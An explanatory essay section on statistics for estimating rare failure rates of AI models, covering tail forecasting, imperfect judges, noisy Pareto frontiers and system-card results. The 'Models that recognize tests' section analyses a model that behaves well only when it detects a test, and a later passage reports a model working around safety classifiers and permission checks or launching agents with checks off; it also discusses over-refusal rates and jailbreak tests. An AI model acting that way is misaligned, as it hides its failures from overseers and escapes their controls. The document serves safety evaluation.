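Importance sampling estimates the risk of requests that a developer already has, but a deployed model will receive millions of others. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk among those others using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

They first convert each request's failure chance $p$ into a score:

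$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out the small values. A chance of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a chance of 1% has −1.53, and a chance of 50% has 0.37. For a wide class of distributions, the share of requests above a given score falls exponentially once the score is high enough. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

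Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The most dangerous of $n$ requests should have a score $\psi$ at which $S(\psi)$ is roughly $1/n$, which gives $\psi = -(\log n+b)/a$. Reversing the transformation converts this score into the request's chance of failure.

Suppose a developer tests 900 requests and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. A tenfold increase in the number of requests then adds 0.5 to the highest score, and the other two rows follow:

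| Number of requests | Highest score | Failure chance of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 900 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 9,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 90,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

No request in the test fails more than about 1% of the time, but the forecast is that some request among 90,000 will fail nearly 20% of the time.

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, they were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, they were that close in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half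 the time, so this one tends to overestimate, but about a third of its forecasts would still falsely reassure a developer. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test requests.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 responses to each request and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them. These forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of 1.5 on average. Sampling this way takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce it. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling with their reworded requests, forecasting the worst risk among 70% of them from the other 30%. The forecasts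 were close, but the split was random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both parts, which makes forecasting easier.

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the general problem in an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input makes a very small model choose one particular next word, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs worked best. A second approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. It was less accurate but still beat plain sampling, and it works without finding any failing inputs.

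Importance sampling often finds no failures in this setting and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the choice of method in such cases depends on which errors matter more. Their new method usually did better when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when they penalized underestimates heavily. Penalizing underestimates heavily is more appropriate for serious failures, since an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an overestimate usually leads to more testing.

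### Which requests the estimate is about

A change in the population of requests can move a failure probability more than a change in the model. Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests and on 1% of malicious ones. If 0.1% of requests are malicious, the overall rate is

$$0.999\times0.000001+0.001\times0.01\approx 0.000011$$

or 11 per million. If the malicious share rises to 1%, the rate rises to about 101 per million, although the model is exactly the same. Separate rates for ordinary and malicious requests would let readers work out the total for whatever mixture they expect.

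Knowing which requests are risky also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The company samples content more often if it has many views or a high risk score, then weights each item to correct for the oversampling. A developer could do the same with requests. Say the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a classifier marks as risky 1% of requests that together account for 90% of failures. A plain sample of 100,000 requests has a standard error of about 32% of the true rate. If the developer takes half the sample from the risky 1%, the standard error falls to about 15%. Most of the remaining error comes from the other 99% of requests, so the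 developer still has to sample those too.

Attackers are harder to include because they don't form a fixed population. They read refusals, change their wording and share what works, so a sample of last month's attacks understates the risk from next month's. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and did not study adaptive attackers. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, which would represent ordinary users better than determined attackers. For attackers, a developer can usefully report how often a team with stated skills, access and time succeeded, but multiplying that rate by a number of users does not give an expected number of failures.

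### Models that recognize tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell the difference may not. Suppose it recognizes a fraction $\rho$ of test requests as tests, never fails on those, and fails with probability $P$ on all other requests. The measured rate is then

$$P_{\text{test}}=(1-\rho)\,P$$

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, the measured rate is a tenth of the true one, and three million clean responses support a bound of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognizes all of them, no sample is large enough to bound the true rate. The upper bound from a clean test therefore depends on an assumed value of $\rho$, which the test does not measure.

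Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how the original model would respond to the same test requests. Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case of a model that uses clues to detect whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest testing on a population of requests broad enough to give every possible real request at least a tiny probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic response with methods for rare events. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident. Nobody can yet do this for a large model. In the meantime, developers can reduce the clues by testing on real past requests, with the same tools and system prompt used in deployment.

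### When most of the flags are false

No developer can pay people to read three million responses, so an automated judge usually does the labeling. Let $s$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses it flags by mistake. The share of all responses that it flags is

$$F = sP + f(1-P)$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable responses. Among a million responses, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 acceptable responses. Ten of every eleven flags are therefore false, and the flagged share is eleven times the true failure rate. These false flags also make improvements hard to detect. If fine-tuning halves the true failure rate, the flagged share falls by less than 5%, from 0.110% to 0.105%.

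A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for many judges. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for models that take audio input, people checked 500 of an automated judge's labels. The judge had missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%, apparently because it reacted to the topic instead of the content. The sample may be harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the judge also wrongly flagged 14% of safe responses in ordinary traffic, it would raise about 1,400 false flags for every real failure at a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's figure of 0.17% for o1 is also a rate of flags, and it is weak evidence of the rate of deception without the monitor's error rates. Importance sampling with an imperfect judge also estimates the probability of a flag rather than a failure.

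If the judge's error rates are known, the standard correction is to solve the equation for $P$, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

$$\hat P=\frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $(0.0011-0.001)/(1-0.001)$ gives the true rate of about 0.0001. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to test a model against a limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a judge that catches 90% of failures, the flagged share has to be below $0.001+0.899\times0.0001=0.109\%$. A model that never fails would have a flagged share of 0.100%, so the test has to detect a difference of less than 0.01 percentage points.

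The difficulty is that $f$ also has to be estimated, from responses that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For rare failures and a very large number of machine-labeled responses, its main part simplifies to a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

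where $m$ is the number of acceptable responses that people have labeled. The method works well for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give an interval 10 percentage points wide. But to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%, the judge in the example would need about *ten million* human labels. If people simply labeled responses directly, without the judge, one million would be enough. In general, the correction saves human work only when the judge's false-positive rate is lower than the failure rate it is supposed to measure.

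*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together. The paper also considers PPI++, which has similar limits. PPI++ starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large sample and the human-labeled one. With a few thousand human labels and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the human-labeled sample will usually contain no failures, so PPI++ will usually start from zero.

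Having people review the flags takes much less work. In the example, reviewers would read about 1,100 flagged responses out of a million and confirm 100 of them. This gives the right rate, with a standard error of 10% of that rate, for about a thousandth of the work of reading everything. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, experts review the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate before the company accepts the change as real. Dobi and colleagues choose the judge's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable, because at low rates false positives distort the result far more than misses do. A second automated judge could reduce the reviewers' work further, but two judges that are triggered by the same alarming words will make many of the same mistakes.

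Reviewing flagged responses doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. If people also read 10,000 unflagged responses and find no failures, the upper bound on missed failures is 3 in 10,000, three times the rate already confirmed. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 reviews, again with no failures found. Alternatively, reviewers can test the judge on known failures and divide the confirmed rate by the share it catches. For the judge in *SARSteer*, which caught 183 of 186, this would raise the estimate by less than 2%. But a collection of known failures includes only those that somebody noticed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that its judge does not detect. Such failures would be missing from both the estimate and the collection used to test the judge.

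## Drawing a frontier from noisy measurements

If a developer plots the estimated helpfulness and failure rate of many checkpoints and keeps the undominated ones, the resulting frontier will usually look better than the models are, because a checkpoint can reach it through luck in testing.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the developer tests each on 2,000 requests. Each checkpoint has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is $1-0.865^{20}$, or 94.5%. The developer would plot that checkpoint at zero and call it the safest, although its true failure rate is the same as the others'.

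### Selection in two dimensions

Noise in the helpfulness scores can also make a checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose the same 20 checkpoints all have a true helpfulness of 60%, and the developer measures each with 1,000 comparisons. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 63% on average. If the errors in the two measures are independent, two or three checkpoints will typically look undominated (2.4 on average), although all 20 have the same operating point. When two undominated checkpoints have different scores, the one with the higher helpfulness score always has more observed failures, so the plot will also show a tradeoff that does not exist.

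The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of test items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep the ones that score well. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the items used for selection was too high by 10.8 points with 16 items, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (Shir, Roslund and colleagues, 2011) describes laboratory experiments that used an algorithm to shape laser pulses for two competing goals. The algorithm kept varying the best settings found so far. In the first experiment, the measured frontier dominated the results of unshaped pulses. When the researchers measured the same settings again, the average results were much worse, and no better overall than those of unshaped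 pulses. The most attractive compromise on the frontier had apparently been an outlier.

Their simulations suggest this happened because the algorithm kept a lucky result until something beat it, and many apparently different points on the frontier were nearly identical settings whose measurements differed by chance. In a second experiment, the team re-measured the surviving settings every ten rounds. The frontier then held up, and it covered 24.5% more area than that of unshaped pulses. The noise came mainly from imperfect control of the pulses, which has no close parallel in testing language models. But a developer who keeps adding checkpoints to a plot without retesting the old ones runs the same risk.

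### Choosing on one test set and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose a shortlist of checkpoints using one set of requests and report their results on a fresh set. In the example, the checkpoint with no failures would average two failures in 2,000 fresh requests, which matches its true failure rate.

Some shortlisted checkpoints will turn out to be dominated on the fresh set. Dropping them from the plot brings part of the bias back, as Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mind the Gap*. They tuned a random forest, a standard kind of classifier, on 1,000 credit records, trading precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) against recall (the share of real positives it finds). They chose a frontier on 200 validation records, re-measured those settings on 200 test records, and drew two new frontiers. The optimistic one consists of the re-measured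 points that no other point dominates, and the pessimistic one of the points that dominate no other. A developer who picks a setting by its validation scores could end up on either. The areas under the frontiers were:

| Settings tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

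Going from 200 to 500 settings improved the validation frontier but made the pessimistic one worse. These results come from one random split of one small dataset, so the sizes of the gaps mean little, but the same thing can happen to any developer who searches for longer without testing on more data.

The developer should therefore fix the shortlist before seeing the fresh results and publish every re-measured point. The shortlist also has to be short, because a developer who put all 20 checkpoints on it and then published the best would be using the fresh results to choose.

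Fresh requests are sometimes scarce, and statistical corrections can remove some of the bias without them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of the tasks in each of several benchmarks and rescored the leader on the other half. The leader's original score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. The correction draws many smaller random samples from the same tasks, finds the leader in each, and measures how far its score in the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. It then scales down the average excess to account for the larger number of tasks in the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The median new leader on that benchmark in 2025 improved the record by only 0.8 points.

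This correction works less well for rare failures. A checkpoint with no failures in the full test also has none in any sample drawn from that test. In the 20-checkpoint example, the correction would remove less than half of the error.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead use each test item for both choosing and scoring. After fixing a shortlist, they split the items many times, each time choosing a candidate on one part and scoring it on the other, and average the results. This estimates how well the developer's way of choosing performs, but it cannot replace a fresh test of the model the developer plans to release.

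### Four sources of noise

A fresh test removes the selection bias but not the random error. Suppose a developer trains a setting with $S$ random seeds, tests each resulting model on the same $n$ requests with $K$ responses to each, and uses $J$ versions of the judge. If the sources of error are independent, the variance of the measured failure rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SnK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}$$

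More requests shrink only the middle two terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these into request noise, which comes from differences between requests in their chance of failure, and response noise, which comes from the model's random choice of response to a given request. Extra responses to the same requests reduce only response noise, so they are as good as new requests for the scattered model from earlier but add nothing for the concentrated one.

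Judge noise comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed without accounting for judge error. Averaging over several judges and wordings reduces this error but doesn't remove mistakes they share.

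The training seed controls random details such as the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from response noise. Few teams can afford to repeat training runs this way on large models. *SHARD* (2026) reports resampling responses from already trained models because retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much, and acknowledges that resampling is no substitute for retraining.

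Whether seed noise matters depends on the claim. An operating point describes one particular model, so the effect of its training seed is part of the model the developer releases, not an error. Claims that a certain *weight on harm* produces a certain failure rate, or that one training method's frontier lies outside another's, need several seeds.

### Uncertainty about points and whole frontiers

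The simplest way to show uncertainty about an operating point is to draw a box around it, with an interval for helpfulness on one side and an interval for the failure rate on the other. For 95% confidence that *all* the boxes contain the true values, each interval needs more than 95% confidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error equally among the intervals. With 20 checkpoints and two measures there are 40 intervals, so each needs 99.875% confidence. For a checkpoint with no failures in 2,000 requests, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.15% to 0.37%. However, *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) points out that bounds that hold for all candidates together also hold for whichever one the developer selects.

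Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, use such boxes to decide which checkpoints to discard. A box's best corner combines the highest plausible helpfulness with the lowest plausible failure rate, and its worst corner combines the lowest plausible helpfulness with the highest plausible failure rate. They discard a checkpoint only if another checkpoint's worst corner dominates its best corner. With at least 95% probability, the remaining set contains every truly undominated checkpoint.

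They also adapted the rule to find the best option under a limit, and tested it on a simulated queueing network with 1,001 settings. The aim was to minimize idle time without exceeding a limit on waiting time. The box method kept 54 settings on average, and the best one was among them in all 1,000 trials. A rival method based on resampling kept 12 on average, but included the best setting in only 95 trials. The comparison is slightly unfair because the rival method is designed to give a different guarantee, but it clearly shows that a short list isn't necessarily reliable.

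A developer can also calculate the probability that one checkpoint dominates another. In the first example, checkpoint B had 64% helpfulness and 20 failures per 100,000 requests, while C had 62% and 35. Suppose helpfulness was measured on 2,000 comparisons per checkpoint and failures on 100,000 requests. If all values were equally plausible beforehand and the errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that B is more helpful than C and about a 98% chance that it is safer. The probability that B dominates C is about 88%, so its dominance is less certain than it looks on the plot.

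Testing both checkpoints on the same requests can settle such comparisons sooner. The variance of the difference between scores $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so it falls when the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose one checkpoint fails on 60 of 200,000 requests and the other on 40, with 30 requests in common. Those 30 say nothing about which checkpoint is safer, which leaves 30 failures against 10. Two equally safe checkpoints would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives about 5%.

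Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is 11 percentage points when their scores are treated as unrelated, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem. Those figures are for correct answers. Pairing doesn't help when failures are rare and scattered, because two checkpoints almost never fail on the same request.

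Uncertainty about the frontier as a whole takes another step. Pandita, Bilionis and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget*, describe it with an attainment function. For helpfulness $h$ and failure rate $f$, this is

$$a(h,f)=\Pr(\text{some checkpoint has helpfulness} \ge h \text{ and failure rate} \le f)$$

To estimate the probability that at least one checkpoint meets a given target, the developer draws many plausible sets of true values for all the checkpoints and counts how often one does. The targets with a probability of at least 95% give the inner edge of a band for the frontier, and those with at least 5% give the outer edge. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) instead extends rays from a fixed reference point and records how far along each ray the frontier lies in each draw, which also gives an average frontier. The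 same draws show how likely each checkpoint is to be on the frontier, which *NOSTRA* (2025) estimates as the share of draws in which no other option dominates it.

These methods can repeat the selection bias if the developer estimates each checkpoint separately. In the 20-checkpoint example, every checkpoint fails 0.1% of the time, but draws from separate estimates would typically give a probability above 99% that some checkpoint fails no more than 0.05% of the time. This happens because the lowest of 20 uncertain values is too low in nearly every draw.

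A joint statistical model reduces the problem by pulling the estimates toward each other. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a similar adjustment removed most of the average bias, but the remaining bias in individual settings with 16 test items ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Calculating the band only for a short list of checkpoints, using fresh results, is safer.

### Deciding what to train and test next

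A developer can also use these uncertainties to plan the sweep. The usual method tries to increase the frontier's hypervolume (the area it dominates), measured up to a reference point that marks the worst values of interest. With a reference point of 50% helpfulness and 100 failures per 100,000 requests, the three frontier checkpoints from the first example cover the following area:

- D (70%, 40 failures) covers $20\times60=1{,}200$.
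- B (64%, 20 failures) adds $14\times20=280$.
- A (55%, 5 failures) adds $5\times15=75$.

The total is 1,555. A new checkpoint with 67% helpfulness and 25 failures would add $3\times15=45$, which is its *hypervolume improvement*.

Before training, the developer can only predict the new checkpoint's scores. Expected hypervolume improvement averages the gain over the plausible predictions, but the standard version treats the measured frontier as exact. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, developed a version for noisy measurements:

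1. Fit a statistical model that predicts helpfulness and failures from the training settings and allows for measurement error.
2. Draw one plausible set of true values for every setting tested so far and for the candidate.
3. Find the frontier of the tested settings in that draw, and calculate how much area the candidate would add.
4. Repeat for many draws, average the results, and train the candidate with the highest average.

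In symbols, the value of a candidate setting $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathrm{HVI}\big(f_t(x)\mid P_t\big)$$

where HVI is the hypervolume improvement, $f_t(x)$ is the candidate's pair of scores in draw $t$, and $P_t$ is the frontier in that draw. Suppose there are two equally likely draws, and the candidate scores 67% and 25 failures in both. In one, B has 20 failures as measured, and the candidate adds 45. In the other, B was lucky and really has 35, and the candidate adds 135. Its value is therefore 90, twice what the standard version would calculate.

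On an artificial problem with heavy noise, the standard version kept searching for improvements on lucky results and found a clumped frontier, while the version that accounts for noise found a well-spread one. But Daulton and colleagues assume normally distributed errors, which fits poorly when a checkpoint has two or three failures. A developer would need to replace the error model with one for counts.

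The formula also gives no value to retesting a checkpoint, because each draw's frontier already takes that checkpoint into account. Extra tests therefore need a separate rule. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes one that also uses random draws. The rule finds the frontier in a draw, removes those options, finds a second frontier among the rest, and tests an option from one of the two frontiers. Clearly dominated checkpoints rarely appear on either frontier, so most of the extra tests go to the close contenders.

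### From sweep to published band

The whole procedure might look like this for a developer who expects between 5 and 40 failures per 100,000 requests:

1. Write down the population of requests, the definition of a failure, the judge and the rule for choosing a shortlist.
2. Train 16 checkpoints with different weights or limits on harm. Test each on 20,000 requests and measure its helpfulness with 1,000 comparisons.
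3. Use noisy expected hypervolume improvement to choose four more settings, then train and test them in the same way. This brings the total to 400,000 responses.
4. Discard the clearly dominated checkpoints and spend another 200,000 responses on those near the frontier.
5. Fix a shortlist of five.
6. Test all five on the same 500,000 fresh requests, and measure the helpfulness of each with 5,000 new comparisons. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable responses, people will have about 2,500 false flags to review as well as the real failures.
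7. Calculate ten intervals with 99.5% confidence each, which gives at least 95% confidence in all of them together.

The results might be as follows, with failures per 100,000 requests:

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness, fresh test (%) | Failures, first tests | Failures, fresh test | Joint interval for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 56 | 0 | 5 | 2.6–8.5 |
| Q | 61 | 8 | 12 | 8.1–17.0 |
| R | 64 | 14 | 20 | 14.8–26.3 |
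| S | 63 | 18 | 29 | 22.7–36.4 |
| T | 70 | 34 | 40 | 32.5–48.6 |

The helpfulness intervals are about 2 points either way. Every failure rate is higher than in the first tests, as expected from the selection effect. S looked more helpful than R in the first tests, at 66%, but R now appears to dominate S. The probability that R does dominate S is about 85%, and R's worst corner does not dominate S's best corner, so the developer publishes S with the others.

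To draw the band, the developer joins the worst corners of the five boxes in a staircase for the inner edge and the best corners for the outer edge. With at least 95% confidence, the true frontier of these five checkpoints lies between these edges. The band does not cover judge errors or variation between training seeds. The developer could show judge errors by relabeling a sample with other judges, and seed variation by retraining each of the five settings with, say, three seeds and plotting the extra points.

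The fresh test takes most of the resources, and it matters most for the safest checkpoint. With only 50,000 fresh requests, P might show two failures, and its interval would run from about 0.1 to 20 per 100,000, which is too wide to show that P is safer than R.

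## What developers publish and what a full report would contain

Companies usually publish a single operating point for each model, mostly in system cards. Some recent cards contain two points for the same model, and a few other documents show what happens when a company adjusts a filter. Together, these sources show part of the tradeoff curve.

### Two operating points from one model

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported how often each of five Claude models responded harmlessly to harmful requests, and how often each refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects (over-refusal). Both sets of requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt. It also tested four of them with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website. None of the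 tests used the production filters.

| Model | Harmless responses, API (%) | Over-refusal, API (%) | Harmless responses, claude.ai (%) | Over-refusal, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 0 | 99.53 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 99.20 ± 0.07 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
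| Mythos 5 | 97.09 ± 0.20 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | – | – |

The two Fable 5.1 points come from one set of weights. Adding the system prompt cut harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of 11, and raised over-refusal from zero to 0.34%. The other three models with both results moved in the same direction, but at different prices:

| Model | Fall in harmful responses (points) | Rise in over-refusal (points) | Ratio |
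|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4.86 | 0.34 | 14 |
| Opus 5 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 6 |
| Fable 5 | 2.60 | 0.58 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.53 | 0.95 | 3 |

These ratios don't measure the tradeoff in real use, because the two rates come from different sets of requests. Suppose a million real requests include 1,000 like the harmful test set and 50,000 like the harmless one. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt would then prevent about 49 harmful responses and add 170 refusals, or 3.5 refusals for each harmful response prevented. If only 100 of the million were like the harmful test set, the ratio would rise to 35 refusals for each harmful response prevented.

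On the API, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both dominate Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The error bars don't overlap in these comparisons, except slightly on harmlessness between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. None of the other three models is dominated, but two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic, and these tests left out the production safeguards. The 0.15-point gap between them is within the error bars and is probably noise.

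Fable 5.1 is on the API frontier only because of its 0% over-refusal, which has no error bar. The table does not state a confidence level for the other error bars. If they are 95% intervals, the width of the one for Fable 5.1's harmless responses implies about 3,600 independent responses, compared with about 53,000 for Opus 5. Zero refusals on 3,600 harmless requests would not rule out a true rate of up to about 0.08%. Fable 5.1 might therefore refuse harmless requests at least as often as Fable 5, in which case Fable 5 would dominate it.

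On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 is clearly better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both harmlessness and over-refusal. Fable 5 scores 0.01 points higher than Fable 5.1 on harmlessness, a difference far smaller than the error, but its over-refusal is clearly higher. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice on claude.ai for anyone who cares about these two measures. A reader who saw only the API column would think Fable 5.1 was the least safe of the five.

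The 5.33% also includes less serious failures, because Anthropic grades these responses conservatively to see a wider range of problems. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still graded them as harmful because of the procedural detail.

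The card does give one figure for rare failures in real use. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found that it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is fewer than 10 per 100,000, about the scale a safety axis for rare failures needs, but the table covers a different kind of failure.

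### OpenAI's Safety Pareto chart

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, includes a "Safety Pareto chart" that plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against its helpfulness on legitimate requests. OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra dominates them. This claim is useful, but it only compares Astra with older models, so the chart doesn't show whether a different version of Astra would have dominated the released one.

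The safety tests behind the card's main results also favor new models. OpenAI built them from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For example, an old and a new model might each fail on 1% of requests, always the same ones for each model, where the two sets are unrelated. If the developer tests both models on the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one 1% of the time, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which attackers had designed against earlier models. Astra may well be safer than GPT-5.6, but the gap on such tests is weak evidence of the size of the gap in use.

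The card's plot of success against attacker budget avoids part of this problem. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts to its answers. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The success rate is therefore one minus the chance of at least one failure, so the plot can distinguish scattered failures from concentrated ones. In the next table, a model with scattered failures and a model with concentrated failures both fail on 1% of single attempts, but the concentrated model's failures all come from one harmful goal in 100.

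| Attempts per goal | Scattered model succeeds (%) | Concentrated model succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 100 | 37 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 99 |

Real attackers learn from their failures, so a real curve may fall faster than the scattered model's. OpenAI kept the attackers in this test out of training, which makes Astra's improvement on it better evidence than its score on known jailbreaks. The plot doesn't show helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would score 100% at any budget.

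Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This, too, is only one of the two rates that make up an operating point. Astra also has more than one operating point by design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, but gives no rates for flagged users or for everyone else.

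### A filter change with one number

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as a deliberate tradeoff, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On August 7, 2026, the company replaced the filter with a retrained one that reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company says it checked that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for the harmful requests the filter misses.

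Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter got better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones or just let more of both through. Suppose 100 of 100,000 biology requests are dangerous, and the old filter diverted 90,000 requests, including 99 of the dangerous ones. An 85% cut in diversions leaves 13,500.

| Filter | Requests diverted | Dangerous requests missed |
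|---|---|---|
| Old | 90,000 | 1 |
| New, if it separates requests better | 13,500 | 1 |
| New, if it is mostly looser | 13,500 | 10 |

"About 85% fewer fallbacks" would be true of both versions of the new filter. The first, an outward shift, is likely because Anthropic says it rewrote the rules that define harmless uses and retrained the filter on new data instead of just raising its threshold. But even an improved filter can miss more harmful uses than the old one did.

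For cybersecurity, the Fable 5.1 card reports both how well the filter catches harmful requests and how much legitimate work it blocks. The filter flagged essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, and it blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's filter did, though more than Opus 5's. However, a test with a perfect score can't detect a change in misses from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Anthropic says that because the model is better at hacking, the company kept a wider safety margin while it works on the filter's accuracy.

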